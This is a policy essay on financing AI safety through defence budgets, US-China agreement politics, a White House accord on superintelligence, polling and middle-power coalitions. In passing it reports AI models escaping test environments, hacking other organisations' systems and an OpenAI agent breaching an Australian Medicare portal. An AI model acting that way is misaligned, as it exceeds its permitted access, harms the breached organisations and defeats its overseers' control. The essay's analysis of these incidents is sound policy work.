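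Most of the defences against AI misuse in the previous section could fit that description. In 2025, 1.5% of Britain's GDP was about $56 billion, some 700 times the planned annual budget of its AI Security Institute. If Britain spent 1% of this allowance on AI risks, that would be about $560 million a year.

The category is so loosely defined, however, that a government could meet the target without buying anything new. SIPRI warns that NATO has given little guidance on what counts, which encourages members to reclassify civilian projects as military ones. Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily. A government that can meet the target with such projects has little reason to pay for software repairs as well.

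European Pravda's *NATO allies agree on 5% GDP defence spending* (2025) reports that NATO members will review the balance of spending in 2029. They could use the review to say which work on AI counts and to ask for proof that it is new. SIPRI's figures would leave out some of this work, because its definition of military spending excludes civil defence. If a government moved money from tanks to emergency stocks of masks, SIPRI would record a fall in military spending.

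### Securitisation

Securitisation is a theory in political science of how calling something a security threat unlocks money and powers, whether or not the danger is real. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver coined the term, and he set out the theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book.

In their account, somebody with authority, such as a president or a general, presents a danger as a threat to the survival of something people value and asks for measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The attempt succeeds only if the audience agrees. The audience might be voters, legislators or military commanders, depending on who can grant the request. With their agreement, a government can break its usual rules, for example by keeping secrets or borrowing more than it normally may.

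Germany's constitution, for example, limits the government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP. In 2025 parliament exempted defence spending above 1% of GDP from that limit, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and doubts about American protection had made more military spending seem urgent. The exemption also covers civil protection and the security of computer systems. A minister can therefore ask to borrow beyond the limit to protect power stations from AI-assisted hackers, but not to repair schools.

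Securitisation tends to make mistakes harder for outsiders to spot, because officials who treat a subject as a matter of survival often classify information and discourage argument. Secrecy is a poor fit for loss of control, because a laboratory that learns how its model escaped would help others by telling them. The political scientist Daniel Deudney raised another problem in 1990, when environmentalists wanted governments to treat pollution as a security threat. He argued that national security encourages people to think of "us" against "them", whereas environmental problems require countries to cooperate.

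CAISI's work shows some of this tendency. Its focus areas include tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries, according to NIST (2026). The money requested for 2027 would pay for tests of cyber, chemical and biological dangers and for analysis of Chinese models, and the stated aims include American "dominance over foreign competitors". The dangerous abilities CAISI looks for would threaten both countries, but Chinese officials might hesitate to share test results with an office that is also meant to help America outcompete China.

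### How Congress came to pay for Soviet disarmament

The best precedent for using defence money to reduce a shared danger is the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet republics secure and destroy their weapons. In August 1991 hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. They failed, but American politicians began to wonder who would control the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons if the country fell apart.

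Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, the Democrats who chaired the Senate and House Armed Services committees, wanted to spend $1 billion of the defence budget on humanitarian aid and on dismantling the Soviet arms complex. They inserted the plan into a $291 billion defence bill while a committee was reconciling the two chambers' versions.

On 13 November, backers of the $1 billion Soviet aid plan had to take it out of the Pentagon's bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*, conservative Republicans started the opposition, but Democratic leaders were also a problem because they were accusing President George H. W. Bush of ignoring Americans' needs in hard economic times. Harris Wofford, a Democrat, had just won a surprise Senate victory in Pennsylvania with that message. Bush would say only that he had "no objection" to having discretion to use the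 money. Nunn complained that senators privately told him the plan was right but their constituents wanted help first.

Nunn expected to try again the following year, but the Senate approved a new version by 86 votes to 8 before the end of November. Nunn now had a Republican partner, Richard Lugar of Indiana. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who later became defence secretary, had briefed senators on a study of what could happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the state collapsed. The new plan concentrated on those weapons and cost less than half as much. It allowed the president to use up to $400 million from existing defence accounts, but did not require him to.

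The sponsors had turned a request to help Soviet citizens into a request to protect Americans from stray warheads. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticised the programme, even the firmest opponents of foreign aid saw the value of that. The price also helped, since it was about 0.14% of the original defence bill, a similar share to the AI measures in the example above.

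### What Nunn-Lugar achieved and how it ended

The programme started slowly. GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) reported in July 1992 that the programme had enough money, but that most of the $400 million had not yet been assigned to specific projects. American and Russian officials first had to agree on what to do and who could enter which sites. In the early years the Pentagon also had to take the money from its other accounts, and some of its permission to use that money expired. Congress later gave the programme its own funds.

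The Pentagon programme received between $300 million and $400 million a year from 1992 to 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. The energy and state departments later took on related work. Total annual funding passed $1 billion, and the aim widened to keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from leaking out of the region, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

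Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had inherited more than 3,000 strategic nuclear warheads between them, and by the end of 1996 they had sent them all to Russia. By 2013 the programme had helped to deactivate about 7,600 warheads and to destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. Arms treaties already required many of these cuts, and the three new states also received security assurances, but American money paid for work that their governments could hardly afford. Critics argued that the money also let Russia spend more of its own on new weapons, which is hard to rule out.

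In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement on the same terms. It was richer by then and did not want to keep receiving aid or admitting Americans to sensitive sites. A narrower agreement replaced the old one in 2013. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, both countries cut back their nuclear cooperation, and from 2015 Russia refused most of the remaining American help.

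The programme's military funding later made it easier for Russia to cast suspicion on its work. The Pentagon had used the programme to improve public health laboratories in Ukraine so that they could store and study dangerous germs safely. In March 2022 Russia claimed, without good evidence, that these laboratories were part of an American biological weapons programme.

Congress is unlikely to pay Chinese companies to be careful with AI, and Beijing would almost certainly refuse the money. The Soviet Union was collapsing when its leaders wanted help with weapons they could not look after, whereas China has a growing military budget and sees AI as a source of strength. A closer equivalent today would be the joint test of monitoring equipment described earlier, with each government paying its own costs.

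The domestic politics are more encouraging. Nunn and Lugar succeeded by asking for a small sum to address a specific danger to Americans. A senator could make a similar case for testing whether an AI agent can escape its developer's control, without endorsing a theory of superintelligence. But the coup had already frightened senators, and Britain's new spending also followed the incidents of 2026. Without such shocks, equally good arguments might have failed.

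### Who would gain and who would lose

The armed services would lose most if money moved within a fixed budget. The 2027 budget request includes $252.3 billion for the Army, $377.5 billion for the Navy and $391.1 billion for the Air Force, according to Janes, a defence publisher. One per cent of the Navy's share is about $3.8 billion. The Senate committee added half that amount for a second destroyer, so an admiral could reasonably describe a 1% cut as the loss of two destroyers. The services would object less while their budgets were rising, because Congress could take the money from the increase.

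Contractors would resist for similar reasons. About 52% of the request is for munitions, planes, tanks and ships, according to a Defense Department account. The Institute for Progress argues that the government could close CAISI's funding gap for the price of one F-35A fighter. The Senate committee wants five more of these aircraft than the administration requested, at about $141 million each, which shows how much easier it is to fund a familiar product. Nunn and Lugar reduced contractors' resistance by favouring American technology and companies where possible, so that firms such as Bechtel and Raytheon could earn money from destroying Soviet weapons.

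AI companies could gain as suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits, more than the £165 million of public money for its laboratory and countermeasures. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and scientists who build their methods around one company's model may find it hard to switch. Companies would have less reason to support a public tester that could delay their next release.

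Intelligence agencies would probably gain staff, money and access to frontier models. They would be useful in verification, but they have conflicting interests in secure software, because they use flaws to spy. America's National Security Agency reportedly knew about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before it told the company. In April 2017, hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. The next month, the WannaCry attack used the tool and disrupted British hospitals, many of which had not installed Microsoft's fix.

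Legislators have to consider jobs in their districts. In 2026 Congress assigned about $663 million of NIST's $1.85 billion to local and other projects that its members requested, 60 times what CAISI received. A small office that tests AI models employs few people in any district, so it needs support from members who care about the subject, such as Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the June bill.

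How much taxpayers benefit depends largely on where the money comes from. Britain cut its foreign aid budget to pay for more defence, and SIPRI thinks tax rises or further cuts elsewhere will probably have to pay for the next increase. The aid cuts affected the Fleming Fund, which helped poorer countries detect drug-resistant infections. A government that cut disease surveillance abroad to build an AI biosecurity laboratory at home might not make its citizens much safer.

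### Whether security money feeds the race

Some people who want less competition over AI would rather keep defence ministries out of it, because a ministry with a larger AI budget may buy more AI weapons. Their objection is strong when the money is spent on weapons. If military spending raised a lone winner's gain in the earlier prisoner's dilemma from 10 to 12 without changing the payoff from a joint race, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 20% to 37%.

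Chinese planners can also read the American request for autonomous weapons and are likely to respond with larger requests of their own. Brundage and Werner want Washington to calm Chinese fears that American AI threatens Communist Party rule, but openly pursuing military supremacy would strengthen those fears.

Repairing open-source software, by contrast, can protect both the United States and China, because organisations in the two countries run much of the same code. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business, reported a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source program that records what other software does. Hundreds of millions of devices were at risk. The volunteers who maintained Log4j published a fix, which protected computers in both countries.

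Defence budgets have already funded work of this kind. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software, with $29.5 million in prizes. The finalists' systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and most of the flaws the organisers had planted, and the teams agreed to publish their tools. The prizes came to less than 0.003% of the Senate committee's defence bill for 2027.

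Software repair can still become a competition between governments. After the Log4j report, Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it had not told them about the flaw promptly. A government that learns of a flaw first has time to exploit it before others can respond, and American agencies are also tempted to do this. Legislators could reduce that temptation by giving the money for software repair to a civilian agency and requiring the agency to report every flaw to the people who can fix it.

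The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* treats risk as a combination of threat (who might attack, and with what), vulnerability (where systems are weak) and consequence (how bad the damage would be), which offers a way to sort other purchases. Spending to fix weaknesses or limit damage seldom alarms other countries, but spending to reduce threats may, because one way to reduce a threat is to disable someone else's systems.

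A government can also ask whether it would mind its rival having the same thing. Washington would lose little if Chinese hospitals installed the same software fixes, but it would not want China to have the same drone swarms. The Senate committee's $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield, is nominally defensive. But Washington would not welcome a Chinese shield that could stop American missiles, so Beijing has reason to see the American one as part of the race.

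Britain's biosecurity laboratory could encourage cooperation or create suspicion, depending on whether it shares its methods. An outbreak in China could reach London within days, so Britain would benefit if Chinese scientists used the laboratory's detection methods. If the laboratory kept them secret, foreign governments would know only that Britain was studying pathogens with powerful AI, and some would suspect a weapons programme.

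## Who would have to support an agreement at home

An agreement on AI has to satisfy both a rival government and the people at home who must approve it and carry it out. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in 1988. He used the term "win-set" for the deals a leader could get approved at home. Two governments can agree only on a deal that falls within both win-sets.

The 1963 dispute over nuclear test inspections shows how domestic politics can obstruct an agreement. Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections a year because he thought the United States would settle for three. When it asked for more, he felt the Americans had made him look foolish. John F. Kennedy faced senators who thought even seven were too few. Both leaders wanted a complete ban on tests, but neither could easily accept the other's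 number.

Leaders can enlarge a win-set by offering concessions in return for support. To get the partial test ban through the Senate later that year, Kennedy promised his generals a strong programme of underground tests and better equipment for detecting Soviet ones. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. In 2010 Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for American nuclear weapons while seeking votes for a treaty that reduced them. An AI agreement would probably need similar bargains, such as money for chip factories or the armed forces, and some of those could intensify the AI race.

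### Treaties, executive agreements and national laws

An American president could put an AI agreement into law in several ways.

| Form | Who must approve it in the United States | How it can end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | A later president withdraws | Chemical Weapons Convention, approved by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses | A later president withdraws, or Congress repeals the law | The 1972 interim limit on American and Soviet missile launchers |
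| Executive agreement | The president | The next president withdraws | The Paris climate agreement, which the United States joined in 2016 and has since left twice |
| Parallel national laws | Majorities in both houses and the president | Either country repeals its law | A training cap that each country enacts separately |

A treaty is the hardest kind of agreement to get approved in the United States, because 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote. Ordinary legislation is only slightly easier to pass, since it usually needs 60 senators to end debate. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter gave up on a missile treaty he had already signed. In 1999, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

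Senate approval also does not guarantee that a treaty will last. George W. Bush left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Donald Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. A two-thirds vote is useful mainly because it shows a rival that both parties supported the deal at the time, so the next president is less likely to want to leave.

That evidence would matter in Beijing. In the earlier two-state example, a state that put the risks at 10% and 15% had to be 71% sure that its rival would hold back. If Chinese officials thought there was an even chance that the next American president would withdraw from an executive agreement, their confidence would be well below that level. They might still sign if they could detect a withdrawal quickly and lose little by responding late.

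A president can act alone on small matters. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to order companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. A warning channel could survive on executive action alone because it places little burden on anyone. A training cap would cost companies billions of dollars, and they would challenge it in court if Congress had not clearly authorised it. Even a ratified treaty would usually need a separate law before it could bind private firms.

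Parallel laws could work for a cap. Congress could make the American cap apply only while the president certifies that China is enforcing an equivalent one, and China could do the same. The Senate insisted on this kind of symmetry in 1997, when it voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that did not also set commitments for developing countries, including China, over the same period. The two governments would still need to agree on definitions and inspections, but each legislature would be voting on its own law.

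Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier AI. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* assessed the prospects of a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Trump meanwhile signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and gave the government early access to frontier models. A later president could cancel it as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's.

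### Trump's statements from September to November

Any of these routes requires Trump's consent until January 2029, unless Congress overrides a veto. His statements in autumn 2026 varied, but he consistently held that the United States is ahead in AI and must remain so.

On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, reporters in Ireland asked Trump about it. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", then blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 24 September he said he expected no move towards guardrails at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

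Trump gave his fullest explanation two days later. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said of working with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). This is an objection to sharing technology. A joint cap or a ban on AI-designed pathogens would not require the United States to open its models to China, but Trump did not distinguish such agreements from sharing technology. By early October he had again rejected calls to cooperate with China on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

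On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...* (2026), it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump gave it the job of keeping America in the lead, but it is also supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, who have reasons to want more caution. The AP named nobody from the Treasury, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent runs the talks with China.

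The tone changed after Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. Trump told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). His condition was that rules must not leave America in "a deep second position" to China, which he said did not restrict its own companies in this way.

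China does regulate its AI companies. Since 2023 it has required them to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. These rules are mostly about political content and do little to prevent loss of control over AI, but they are binding, and the United States has no federal equivalent. This matters because a president who thinks Chinese companies are unregulated will see any American rule as an advantage for China.

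In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), and Bloomberg quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". But he also told NBC that he favoured minimum guardrails. These statements leave room for a narrow deal that he could present as preserving the American lead, but almost none for a cap that American companies would reach first.

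### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's wording.

It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then undertakes to set up four layers of control:

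1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models do not hack systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to check that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

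The first layer goes further than most government texts of 2026 because it covers models during training as well as after release. The hacking clause also addresses a real problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it to admissions by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had got out of test environments, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems.

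The weak point is that auditors judge whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company that set a low standard and always met it would pass. The company also chooses its auditor, and the four layers do not require anyone to publish audit results or to stop training after a bad result.

The second layer depends on managers listening to their own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have forced the executives to respond, which is an argument for the fourth layer, but it might also have reached the same decision they did.

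The signatories already interpret the accord differently. Basu reported that Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". The text supports both readings, since it states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did so, American auditors would have some of the evidence that a foreign inspector would want. For now, the accord creates no new legal requirements, as Mascellino points out, and gives Beijing nothing to rely on.

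### Companies and investors

Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with Amodei in September that the industry should slow down. The accord their companies signed 17 days later contains no commitment about speed. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent.

An AI company in an assurance game can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. But an executive who expects no agreement can call for one without giving anything up. A better test of sincerity would be whether AI companies support a specific bill that limits all of them and spend money to get it passed.

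So far much of the political money has gone to opponents of strict AI rules. One such fund, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in 2025, largely from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife. Brockman later signed the accord. The sum is more than 11 times the 2026 budget of the American government's AI testing centre. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safeguards. The better-funded side does not always get its way. Many technology companies had wanted a ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

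Investors have more at stake than campaign donors. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If investors demand a 10% annual return and a slowdown postpones all profits by a year, the two companies together would lose about 9% of their value, or roughly $310 billion. The loss could be much lower, because the companies would also postpone some of their spending. But even a loss of $31 billion, a tenth of that estimate, would justify a very large lobbying campaign.

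Altman said that OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". A private company has more freedom to accept a delay, because it does not have to explain a falling share price each quarter. Once pension funds own AI shares, millions of voters will also have a reason to dislike a pause.

The government may acquire a similar interest. Transformer reports that senior officials have discussed taking stakes in the major AI companies, and that Altman has raised the idea of OpenAI giving up shares voluntarily. A stake could give officials a say when a company decides whether to release a dangerous model, but the treasury would also lose money whenever the government ordered a pause.

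### Data centres on the ballot

American voters have had few chances to vote on AI itself, but on 3 November 2026 many could vote on the data centres that house it. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, and Political Wire reported that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Before the election, *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) noted that concern about these projects crossed party lines.

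Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the results are not evidence of support for a treaty on superintelligence. A company could satisfy many of these voters without making its models safer, by paying for its own power plant or building in the next county.

The votes could still affect an agreement in two ways. They give politicians of both parties a reason to stand up to AI companies publicly, which makes a limit less risky to propose. They also slow construction in America but not in China, so officials who fear losing the lead may try to override local objections. Campaigners who want an international cap would do better to offer these towns something concrete, such as mandatory reports on large sites' power consumption, which inspectors could also use.

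### What polls show

For several years, polls have found that large majorities favor caution on AI. The table lists some of the more informative American polls, all taken before the incidents of 2026.

| Poll | Adults asked | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 2,444 | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, June 2024 | 1,040 | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries, or moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach |
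| Gallup, April to May 2025 | 3,128 | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe; 5% favoured fast development with little regulation |

Gallup's poll is the strongest of these, because the firm draws its panel at random and has no known stake in the answer. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stricter rules. The 2024 question is also loaded, because few people would oppose keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. Wording affects the results. Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause with a fairly neutral question, while YouGov had found 58% to 61% with other questions.

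Support for restrictions is lower when the question mentions China, but it still exceeds support for speed. The AI Policy Institute also asked whether the United States should use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and tests, or build one as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. Half chose restrictions and 23% chose speed. These figures are not directly comparable with the 75%, because the questions differ in more than the mention of China.

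An experiment from June 2018 provides better evidence. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe had YouGov survey 2,000 Americans about AI and China. Some first read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, some that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and some that humanity should use AI for everyone's good, while a control group read none of these messages. The messages changed opinions very little, although the warning about war slightly reduced support for military investment. Among people who wanted to cooperate with China, 29% also wanted the United States to invest more in military AI, so they had no objection to something like a dual-track approach.

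That experiment is eight years old, and far more people now use AI and have an opinion about Chinese AI. None of these polls asked about foreign inspectors in American data centres or about giving up an AI product that people already use. Support for a treaty would probably fall once opponents began advertising against those details. Politicians can conclude from the polls that voters will not punish them for proposing limits, but not that voters will reward them, because people who favour caution may still choose a candidate for other reasons.

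### Approval and enforcement in China

China's leaders would have little trouble getting an agreement approved. The standing committee of the national legislature ratifies treaties, and it does not reject what the Communist Party's leadership has decided. In the United States, by contrast, 34 senators can block a treaty.

Xi has to reconcile parts of the Chinese state that want different things. The foreign ministry gains influence when China looks like a responsible leader on AI. The planning agency and the industry ministry want faster growth and domestic chips. The Cyberspace Administration, which registers and assesses AI services, cares most about political control. The security ministry would be responsible for keeping foreign inspectors from learning secrets, and the armed forces answer to a separate commission that he chairs. Several of these bodies would object to inspectors in data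 centres, but few would object to a ban on AI-designed pathogens.

Official Chinese language about the dangers of AI has become stronger. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

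An essay in Qiushi shows officials that they may discuss the subject, though it does not commit the leadership to anything. This makes it easier for a ministry to propose a limit without seeming to want China to fall behind. The essay's domestic purpose is probably its more important one, because it is in Chinese and in a journal that party members study, though cynics could say it was meant for foreign readers as part of a campaign to slow the United States.

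Enforcement could fail even if Beijing signed in good faith. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would give each country an AI regulator independent of politics, with the power to shut down projects and dissolve companies. China has no such regulators. In November 2020 its financial authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after Ma criticised them in public. The party can therefore stop a powerful company quickly, but officials below it cannot easily stop one that the party wants to succeed.

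Local governments are another weak point. Their leaders advance by bringing in investment, and many have courted AI companies and data centres. Some may help a favoured company hide a violation. During China's campaign against air pollution, several local governments under-reported emissions, and in 2016 officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into monitoring equipment to lower the pollution readings. Results improved after Beijing sent its own inspectors, who did not depend on local officials.

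The closest precedent is China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining, which uses warehouses full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell to zero that summer and was back above 20% by September. Some miners had apparently kept working in secret. Frontier training would be harder to hide than mining, which can be spread across cheap machines that run separately. But some miners evaded the ban even though the central government fully supported it.

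If American intelligence found an undeclared data centre in Guizhou, it might not be able to tell whether Beijing was violating the agreement or a local official was hiding the site from Beijing. To deal with this, a treaty could let each government report violations it discovers on its own territory without an immediate penalty, and then fix them under supervision. China has some experience of combining party control with outside checks, since IAEA inspectors visit part of its civilian nuclear industry. The party also has committees inside many technology companies, which could report on training runs if their superiors wanted them to.

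None of this makes China uniquely unsuited to an agreement. An American company could also evade a cap with the help of a friendly governor. The United States has the advantage of journalists, courts and employees who can complain in public, but litigation could also delay a cap there for years, which couldn't happen in China.

### Whether it takes a crisis

Governments may limit AI without a disaster first, though many people think they won't. Twelve countries agreed in 1959 to keep weapons out of Antarctica, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, without a disaster in either place. But those bans were easy to accept because nobody had yet invested much in what they prohibited.

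The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 is a better comparison. The Soviet Union said nothing for two days, until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. By September governments had adopted a convention that obliges them to warn each other of nuclear accidents. They moved that fast partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on the subject the year before. Even after such a serious disaster, the convention required governments to share information but did not restrict nuclear power.

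The 2026 incidents followed much the same pattern. After the attack on Hugging Face and other testing incidents, the White House accord included its clause on hacking, and Britain promised its AI Security Institute more money. These are real changes, but no government responded by limiting what OpenAI may train.

The Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare data portal in June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began planning tougher rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The three-month delay is probably the strongest argument for compulsory reporting. It also shows a limit of the US-China incident channel, which would not have warned Australia.

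The most serious news came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that newer "post-quantum" standards were unaffected. Three days earlier, according to The Record, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to those standards. Both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

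The first policy response to the cryptographic discovery was to strengthen defences, in line with the structural approach. It is too early to know whether limits will follow. The discovery could push governments away from limits, because it gives intelligence agencies a concrete example of what a lead in AI might be worth. A state that found such a weakness first and kept quiet could read its rival's messages.

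The evidence from 2026 therefore supports a modest version of the crisis hypothesis. Small shocks led to money, audits, faster repairs and plans for reporting, but not yet to a limit. A larger shock might produce one, or it might lead a government to take over its AI companies and race harder, especially if that government blamed its rival. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, head of ControlAI, argues against waiting for another warning. Even people who doubt that governments will listen have a reason to draft laws and test inspection equipment now. Diplomats had guidelines ready when Chernobyl exploded, but nobody has agreed on equivalent guidelines for an escaped AI system.

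### A coalition of middle powers

If the United States and China won't agree, other countries could begin without them. In January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said of middle powers, "If we're not at the table, we're on the menu." Canada and France have already signed the Paris Call.

Such coalitions have produced treaties before. In 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the UN talks, where any country could block a decision. A little over a year later, 122 countries signed. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The ban still made mines less respectable, and the United States cut back its own use for years. But a ban is hard to keep when a dangerous neighbour hasn't joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave when Russia came to seem more threatening.

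In principle, middle powers have more leverage over AI than they had over landmines. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could together halt the production of nearly all new frontier chips, for American companies as well as Chinese ones. They already restrict supplies to China, but they are very unlikely to threaten to do the same to the United States, because all four depend on it for their defence.

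Using this leverage against China also risks retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. A coalition that promised to share the economic losses from retaliation would be harder to pressure than a single country, but its members would have to agree on that before the first dispute.

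The European Union's leverage comes from its market. It can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, which gives companies a strong reason to test the models they sell in Europe. But companies could also withhold their best models, and the US government could respond with tariffs. European law has much less power over models that an American company uses only for its own research in the United States, and those may be the most dangerous kind.

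Middle powers are better placed to prepare an agreement than to impose one. Britain already has one of the best teams for testing frontier models. A country that both Washington and Beijing can tolerate, such as Switzerland, could host a laboratory where American and Chinese engineers try out monitoring equipment. A coalition of these countries could also apply reporting rules to its own data centres and train inspectors there. If the two leading powers later wanted a limit quickly, they would already have people who knew how to check it.
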